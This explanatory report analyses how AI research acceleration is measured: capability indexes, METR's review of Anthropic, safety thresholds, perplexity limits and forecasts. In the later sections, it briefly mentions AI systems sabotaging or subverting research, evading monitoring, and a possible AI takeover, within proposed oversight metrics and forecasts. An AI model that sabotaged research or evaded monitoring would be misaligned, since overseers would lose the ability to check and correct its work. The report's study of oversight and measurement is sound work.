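A plain average of benchmark scores would be misleading, because different models have taken different tests and the old tests saturate. The ECI instead uses item response theory, which comes from exam design, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. Each model has an ability, *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α, which shows how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is

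score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% if α is 1 and 95% if α is 3. A benchmark with a high α is therefore good at ranking similar models, but it saturates quickly.

The table shows what the formula predicts for three invented models on two benchmarks, both with α = 1.

| Model | Ability | Easy benchmark (difficulty 0) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 5) |
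|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0 | 50% | 0.7% |
| Middle | 3 | 95% | 12% |
| New | 6 | 99.8% | 73% |

The easy benchmark places Middle three units above Old, and the hard one places New three units above Middle, so New is six units above Old. Neither benchmark is much use on its own for comparing Old with New, since New has saturated the easy one and Old can do almost nothing on the hard one. In practice, nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a program finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that together best reproduce all the scores.

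These links are weakest when a model scores near the top of a benchmark. If luck had raised Middle's score on the easy benchmark from 95% to 98%, its lead over Old on that benchmark would have grown from 3 units to 3.9. This is a problem for Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, as METR notes.

The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and combines them with Epoch AI's public data. The overlap between the internal and public scores is small, so a model's AECI isn't directly comparable with its ECI. To test for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen date and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If the index rose 15 points a year before that date and 30 points a year after it, the ratio is 2.

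### The acceleration of 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the public index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon began growing about 40% faster in October 2024. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI also estimates that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. The ratio of these rates is 2.3, which differs from the 1.9 implied by the 90% increase because it compares two kinds of model instead of two periods.

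Single scores are much less precise than these trends suggest. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has an ECI of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 14 points a year, that interval spans about six months of progress.

Epoch AI tested the acceleration more carefully in April 2026, using the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indexes it built itself, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of these four measures, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. To avoid favoring curves that fit noise, it fitted each one to the data up to some date and measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process.

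The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across the three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions, with a one-off jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI can't give a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best.

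The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately trained for. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on skills that are hard to check automatically.

AI assistance can't explain much of this acceleration, because the agents of early 2024 were too weak to do much research. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, argues that the ECI began rising faster at least 18 months before coding AI began to help researchers. Popst attributes the change to companies starting to spend heavily on methods they had hardly used before. Spending can grow very fast from a low starting point, but not for long, so the faster progress might be temporary. Faster growth in a capability index is therefore some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but not enough to establish it.

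### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR assessed a later change between August 12 and October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and how employees use AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free model usage, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

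METR could also see scores for unreleased Anthropic models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR dated each of these models by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it. METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

METR estimated that the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. The earlier period starts in March 2024, so most of it comes after the acceleration that Epoch AI found. METR was therefore measuring a further speed-up.

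The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. From this and the internal evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote that it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

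When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR offers two readings of the difference:

- Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. Its earlier progress would then look slower than it was, and the later speed-up would look too large. On this reading, 1.4 may be closer to the truth.
- Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Scores that mix companies could then hide real progress. For example, if the leading model used to be a competitor's with a score 3 points too high, and an Anthropic model with an accurate score has since taken the lead, a real gain of 20 points would look like 17.

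These readings have very different implications for the 1.9 estimate, and the public evidence doesn't settle which is right. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR also listed overfitting to benchmarks as a reason its estimate could be too high.

### What "twice as fast" means on a scale without units

Epoch AI sets the scale of its capability index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Choosing other numbers would stretch the whole scale evenly and leave the ratio of two slopes unchanged. But a point on the index isn't a fixed amount of ability in the way a kilogram is a fixed amount of mass, so an uneven stretch, which could change that ratio, might describe ability just as well.

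An index might read 120, 135, 150 and 180 at the end of four successive years, making the last gain twice as large as each of the others. If every two points above 150 are instead counted as one, the last reading becomes 165 and the acceleration disappears, although every model keeps its rank. Whether METR's time horizon appears to accelerate also depends on the scale. A horizon that goes from one hour to two, four and eight hours at equal intervals grows steadily on a logarithmic scale, but in hours each gain is double the one before.

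The formula behind the index can set the spacing between models only because it assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. Benchmark designers also affect the spacing by choosing tasks that are hard but not impossible for today's best models. This problem matters in practice. Brinsa attributes METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 to different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and writes that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

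METR's best reply is that the estimate stayed above 1 under every alternative it tried. This supports the claim that progress sped up, but it is much weaker support for the claim that progress doubled, since an estimate of 1.1 would also be above 1 and the speedup would hardly be noticeable.

A measure of efficiency would avoid the problem. If developers needed 1,000 units of computing to reach a certain score last year and need 250 this year, their methods have become four times as efficient, however the score is scaled. If efficiency usually doubles each year, that is two years of progress in one. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, which are meant to measure this kind of gain, but Anthropic redacted them.

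### One big jump or a steeper trend

A single unusually good model can also make progress look faster than it is. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a large improvement on the company's Opus models, and many people suspected it was simply a bigger model. If so, the index would have jumped once and then continued rising at the old rate.

The table shows how far an index that used to rise 15 points a year would be above its old trend after either a one-off jump of 10 points or a lasting increase in its rate to 30 points a year.

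| Time since the change | One-off jump | Doubled slope |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 10 points | 5 points |
| 8 months | 10 points | 10 points |
| 12 months | 10 points | 15 points |

After eight months, a single step and a sustained acceleration look the same. Only later models can separate them, so the unreleased models were especially valuable evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support a single step at Mythos, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with one of its Haiku models.

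There could also have been both a jump and a steeper slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. With a jump allowed at Mythos, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. With the jump moved to ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from it, the slope was 1.69 times the earlier one. Both ratios are well below 1.9 but still show a substantial acceleration.

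dprkay's redrawn trends also show Opus models improving quickly without Mythos in the data, at about 35 points a year compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. This is evidence against the idea that Mythos alone bent the curve. But Anthropic may have trained the newer Opus models partly on the output of Mythos, a technique called distillation, so the Opus models might have been catching up. The two lines would soon cross, so at least one of these rates has to change.

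dprkay's own guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2. With so few models and such wide error bars, the data can't rule that out. It would make the present pace faster than the yearly average, and it matters for forecasts, because a rate that is still rising leads to much earlier dates than one that rose once and stayed there.

### Was AI the cause?

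A company's models can improve faster because it trains them with more compute, better methods, or both. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute was already growing during the earlier period, and the earlier trend reflects that growth, so compute could have made the trend steeper only by growing faster than before. METR could check this against Anthropic's records, which included the compute used in each area of training.

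This doesn't exclude every explanation that involves compute. dprkay points out that METR's statement may apply only to the change in slope, in which case a bigger training run could still have caused part of a jump at Mythos. A company can also move chips from pre-training to reinforcement learning without increasing its total compute. If that shift caused some of the acceleration, as Popst's argument would suggest, the gains should shrink once few chips are left to move. dprkay thinks the share going to reinforcement learning is already so high that Anthropic may not be able to double it again.

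Hiring is another possible cause. Of the 11 researchers METR quoted, one called hiring the biggest factor and another put it among the two biggest. A third favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted the cause. But one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It based this on a judgement of all the evidence it saw rather than a calculation, and none of that evidence was decisive. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted material.

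METR also thinks that other factors probably contributed a lot to the speed-up in late 2025. If the pace has been steady since then, those factors must have faded at about the same rate as AI's contribution grew, which would be a surprising coincidence. dprkay's suggestion that the pace kept rising during 2026 fits METR's account better, because AI would then have added to a speed-up that began for other reasons.

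### How much faster researchers would have to be

One way to check the 80% figure is to calculate how much AI would have to help researchers to cause that much acceleration. If overall progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also puts this speedup at 1.7.

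The next step follows Cotra's reasoning. Progress comes from better methods as well as from larger training runs. If better methods normally supply 60% of it, and training compute keeps growing at the old rate, the methods have to improve

(1.72 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 2.2 times as fast.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally, so the pace of improvement depends on the square root of each. With the same supply of chips, improving methods 2.2 times as fast takes 2.2² ≈ 4.8 times as much research labour. The table applies the same calculation to the low and high figures that METR said wouldn't surprise it.

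| Overall acceleration | Acceleration from AI alone | Methods improve | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.4 times as fast | 2 times |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.2 times as fast | 5 times |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 3.7 times as fast | 13 times |

Cotra's own estimate is about 10 times. Cotra attributes the full doubling to AI and allows for good ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster. The effect would be roughly like every researcher doing ten days of work each day. Cotra stresses that this would be very different from hiring ten times as many people, who would duplicate work and need coordinating.

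In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close to 10. METR gave the polls little weight because people answered with emoji reactions, probably without much thought. The polls also measured reported speed, and METR's earlier survey of technical workers found that people report much larger gains in speed than in the value of their work. The survey's answers about value, 1.4 to 2 times, fit only the top row of the table. Those people worked at many organisations and were using the models of early 2026, so their answers are weak evidence against METR's central estimate, but they suggest taking the low end seriously.

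Small changes in the assumptions also matter a lot. *My picture of the present in AI* works in the other direction, from an engineering speed-up of 1.6 times to an overall speed-up of only 1.15 or 1.2 times. The overall figure is lower because engineering is one part of research labour and labour is one input to progress. If experiments depend more on chips than Cotra assumes, researchers would have to be even faster to explain the same acceleration, which would make it more likely that something besides AI contributed.

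### What Anthropic left out of the public version

Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts, as well as the estimates of algorithmic progress. METR could disclose that redactions had affected its findings and describe in general terms what was missing, but it couldn't publish separate figures for acceleration, or for AI's contribution to it, at each stage of training. Readers therefore can't tell whether pre-training has sped up as much as reinforcement learning.

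Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the details could help competitors, is plausible. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say by how much.

METR disclosed several other limits on its independence. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. These limits are no reason to think that METR's conclusions are wrong, but readers have to trust its judgement where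 the evidence is hardest to interpret.

### Faster at what?

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR makes a narrower claim about well-specified tasks and says the connection to broader real-world abilities is uncertain.

The same concern applies to Epoch AI's results, and the models' poor performance on METR's November judgement tasks gives it some support. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to use for tasks where success is slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. A model could therefore improve twice as fast at coding while improving no faster at deciding which experiments are worth running.

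There are two good replies. First, much of AI R&D is well-specified work, and Bot Mutiny reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, so the acceleration so far hasn't depended on AI doing the whole job. Second, METR saw internal measures of pre-training and reinforcement learning as well as benchmarks, and those measures might show faster progress in the underlying methods even if every benchmark were too narrow. Anthropic redacted much of this evidence, so the public case for a doubling still rests mainly on the AECI.

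### OpenAI's index

OpenAI included its own index, the "OpenAI ECI", in its November report on research acceleration. This index can help show whether the acceleration is specific to Anthropic. Even if the two companies' scores aren't comparable, analysts can compare how much each company's trend has steepened, and when.

The timing would be especially informative because, if AI assistance is the main cause, a company's progress should speed up some months after its researchers start relying heavily on agents. In June 2026, agents' running hours at OpenAI exceeded people's working hours for the first time, so most of the effect on its models should come after that. If OpenAI's trend steepened in late 2025 along with Anthropic's, a cause common to both companies, such as a new training method, would better explain that part of the acceleration. For a fair comparison, OpenAI would need to include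 its unreleased models and date them as METR did, by when the company's own researchers could first use them.

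## How the figures are used in safety rules, pacing proposals and forecasts

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the company's pace of progress as an early warning. The difference between a speed-up of 1.9 times and 2 times therefore matters for the policy, though it is unimportant for most other purposes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have AI R&D thresholds but define them differently.

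### What it takes to cross a threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage risk as its models become more capable. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 has two conditions for dramatic acceleration due to AI:

- Anthropic sees or expects overall capabilities improving at double the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research.
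- AI's work on AI R&D is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The table compares this threshold with those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company and level | What would cross it | Quantity involved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early warning | Progress twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI | Acceleration |
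| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Uplift |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Fully automated AI R&D, shown by a superhuman AI researcher or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Automation or acceleration |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use makes progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Acceleration |
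| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Automation |

A company that doubled its rate of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "Critical" level. Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on "substantially", which leaves more to its own judgement.

The companies don't always measure the quantity that their thresholds refer to. When OpenAI assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it relied heavily on task scores, including MLE-bench and PaperBench, although its "High" level is about uplift. Google DeepMind used RE-Bench to assess Gemini 2.5. Low scores on such tests can be good evidence that a model is below a threshold, but a model can do well on short tasks without helping researchers very much, so high scores don't show that it is above one.

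Anthropic used a wider mix of evidence for its February 2026 risk report, most of it non-public. METR lists internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. In its first review of the report, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it, which a threshold for acceleration covers.

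Outside checks still depend mostly on what the AI company provides. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed the model's AI R&D abilities using Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task and a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

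### An estimate just below the line

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

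METR read both versions. Using the private figures, it worked out that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times, and it argued that readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two". METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

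No available measurement can distinguish an acceleration of 1.97 from one of 2. The rough probabilities below that the true acceleration is above 2 assume that the estimate is as uncertain as METR's later figure for the AECI, which had a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Estimated acceleration | Chance that the true figure is above 2 |
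|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4% |
| 1.7 | 15% |
| 1.97 | 46% |
| 2.03 | 54% |
| 2.5 | 92% |

The evidence behind an estimate of 1.97 is almost the same as the evidence behind 2.03, but a company that looks only at the central estimate would report a crossing at 2.03 and not at 1.97. A better rule would state how sure the company has to be that the threshold has been crossed. If Anthropic treated it as crossed once the chance reached 10%, an estimate of about 1.6 would be enough. That seems more suitable for an early warning, which is meant to leave time to prepare.

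The answer also depends on the earlier rate. *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of METR's findings, reports that the AECI rose 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year after it. But Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest rate the company had sustained, and 15 is an average over 19 months. If Anthropic had sustained 18 points a year for part of that time, the acceleration would be only about 1.6 times (29/18).

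Deciding how much of the speed-up is due to AI is harder still, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be improving without it. 박정환 explains METR's approach with an invented measure that used to double every year, now grows ninefold, and would grow threefold without AI. Because this measure grows exponentially, the acceleration is a ratio of logarithms:

- compared with the past, log 9 / log 2 = 3.2
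- because of AI, log 9 / log 3 = 2.0

If Anthropic's overall pace had exactly doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. A company could report either 2 or 1.8 as its acceleration. AI would probably still count as a "plausible cause" of the doubling, but a stricter rule that required AI alone to double the pace would not yet apply.

Anthropic also notes in its policy that doubling progress is not the same as doubling researcher productivity. A survey in which staff report being twice as productive therefore does not indicate that the company has crossed the threshold.

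By the week of METR's report, Anthropic had stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. METR published its review 113 days after July 15, and in that time the AECI would have risen another nine points at a rate of 29 points a year. An early warning isn't much use to outsiders if the argument over whether the threshold has been met takes that long.

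In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that a company whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it, and expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. The number would then matter less in practice, but outsiders would have to rely on the company's judgement, which thresholds are supposed to constrain.

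### Perplexity as a limit on development

Most proposals to slow AI development also need a measure that several companies can share. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing developers by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity is much older than any of the research benchmarks.

Suppose a model gives the next word in a sentence a probability of 1/2, and the word after it a probability of 1/8. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave both words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

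Researchers usually report the logarithm, which is also the loss that models minimise in pre-training. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N,

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*

The two models above have log-perplexities of 1.39 and 0.69. Pachocki published figures for OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. The table's last column converts his figures into the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

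| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

Small improvements in prediction have thus come with very large changes in what models can do. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, set by perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed common limits in response to Pachocki's post. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI,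 want safeguards required before each step up.

Unlike a benchmark, perplexity doesn't saturate in the usual way, and it could give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee who considers it a better guide than the amount of compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on compute would miss those gains. Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits on.

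A perplexity score doesn't show which abilities a model will have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Developers would have to choose a limit without knowing what it would prevent, though the same is true of most limits on a general measure.

### What perplexity misses

On December 4, Anthropic published its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, and developers can manipulate it. A limit would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than pre-training.

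The evidence for the first drawback is strong. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also compares OpenAI's models.

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose by 22 points, equal to about a year and a half of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate, while perplexity barely changed. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the AECI. Lower loss did go with higher capability when the rest of the training was more alike. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 had both the lower loss and the higher AECI.

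OpenAI's curve supports Kaplan's point. Mowshowitz notes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and reasoning. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that progress. The curve has fallen steeply again since GPT-5.3, so a limit might have more effect now. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, worries that the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on.

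Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with the same perplexity, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores in the whole group (interval 35% to 75%). If the frontier gains 14 points a year, a limit that completely froze perplexity would slow that to about 7.

Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies. They might put more effort into reinforcement learning if they could no longer improve pre-training, so progress could slow by less than half. But developers of open models can train on the output of stronger closed models, so some of the gains at fixed perplexity may come from better pre-training of those closed models. A shared limit would stop those gains too.

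Under a limit, developers would want their models to look worse, which is the opposite of their incentive on a benchmark. Kaplan writes that they could change the result by altering how they train the model or how the test is formatted. For example, a developer could leave text that resembles the test out of pre-training and add it afterwards. The base model would then stay within the limit, and the finished product would lose very little capability.

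Even honest developers would report figures that aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split words into many more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of 1/4. A model that treats the word as one token has a loss of 1.39 per token, while a model that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, has a loss of 0.69 per token, although both predict the word equally well. Measuring the loss per byte of text, as Vals AI does in its training task, would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

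Perplexity could still be one of several measures, which is all that Pachocki proposed. Kaplan wants to combine measures of overall capability, of models' ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research, and offers to share data with OpenAI and others. This would close the most obvious loophole. But Anthropic and METR already find it hard to measure how much AI speeds up AI research inside a single company, so that measure is a weak basis for an agreement between competitors.

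Anthropic has also adopted a rule that doesn't depend on a capability score. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a new model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would leave 76 days to use each model before the next one arrived, while a 90-day wait would keep its researchers a full generation behind. Inspectors can check dates and usage logs more easily than an acceleration factor, but someone still has to decide which models count as new.

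### What companies should have to report

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics covering the extent of automation, the pace of progress and people's ability to oversee it.

| Where the data come from | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on research tasks; AI compared with people and mixed teams; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; compute needed to reach a fixed score |
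| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Operating records | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; incidents in which AI subverts research |
| Company accounts | Number and performance of researchers; how the company divides its compute; compute's share of R&D spending; what AI may do without approval |

The oversight metrics are the main addition to what benchmarks and company scoreboards usually cover. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI R&D needs and how much it gets. For example, suppose agents make 100 important code changes a week and staff review 90 of them. A year later, agents make 1,000 and staff review 300. A company that reported only the number of reviews would appear to have improved, because that number more than tripled, but the number of unreviewed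 changes rose from 10 to 700.

Most of the metrics are ambiguous on their own. Compute's share of R&D spending could rise because AI is replacing researchers or because chips have become more expensive. If researcher headcount also fell and AI took part in more major decisions, automation would be the more likely explanation. Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare safety and capabilities research on the same metrics, since AI could speed up one more than the other. They expect safety research to be harder to speed up if it is harder to measure.

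Companies disagree about how much of this the public should see. Anthropic publishes some figures about its research but redacted most of METR's best evidence to avoid helping competitors. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's perplexity figures give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but argues that shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify publishing them. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to follow OpenAI's example, and Anthropic did four days later.

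A detailed breakdown of which training methods are improving fastest would help outsiders check the acceleration, but it would also help a competitor decide what to work on. Neither Anthropic's public statement that the factor was below 2 nor the admission that it might be above 2 reveals a training method, and it's hard to see how a competitor could have used the admission.

Confidential reporting would solve part of the problem. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect figures such as compute use and subversion incidents, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. That would protect companies' secrets, although a total could hide one company moving much faster than the rest. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would get the unredacted METR report to lawmakers once, while a reporting rule would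 give them comparable figures every few months.

### From a measured speed-up to a date

METR's report had an immediate effect on forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes an update from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, as one of two prominent reactions. Lifland and colleagues at the project now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

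Their main evidence is the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. A higher current pace brings every later milestone closer, and the pace may continue to rise if AI has begun to speed up its own development earlier than forecasters expected.

In an invented example, AI that can replace top researchers is 60 AECI points away, and progress used to be 15 points a year. The table shows how much the forecast changes between METR's central estimate of the speed-up, 1.9, and its low and high figures, 1.3 and 3.

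| Pace from now on | Years to gain 60 points |
|---|---|
| The old rate | 4.0 |
| 1.3 times the old rate | 3.1 |
| 1.9 times the old rate | 2.1 |
| 3 times the old rate | 1.3 |
| 1.9 times the old rate now, doubling every year | 1.3 |

The uncertainty in METR's estimate alone moves the date by almost two years, and nobody knows whether the distance is really 60 points, 30 or 120. The last row matters most for the argument about recursive self-improvement. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year, but one measured speed-up can't show whether the acceleration will compound.

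How much forecasters should change their minds also depends on what they expected. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If the true overall figure is 1.3, it is close to what he expected, and the case for much earlier dates is far weaker. The same evidence has led people to very different conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AIs within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

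Forecasters have also extrapolated the companies' usage figures. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The result depends on the choice of curve. If Claude's share of the work is taken as 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, a straight line through those points reaches 50% in February 2027, but an S-shaped curve like the one behind the ECI reaches it in October 2026. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the remaining tasks are harder to automate.

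Some recent forecasts have underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra gave an 80% chance that the best time horizon at year's end would be below about 40 hours, and by November the best model could finish tasks of roughly that length. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either.

These misses are a good reason not to trust a forecast just because it sounds cautious. They are weaker evidence for any particular date because they aren't independent, since one burst of unexpectedly fast progress can make many forecasts too low at once. Forecasts of time horizons are also much easier to check than forecasts of when AI can replace a research team. A forecaster who underestimated time horizons should probably predict longer ones next time, but may still predict too early a date for AI to do research that no benchmark covers.
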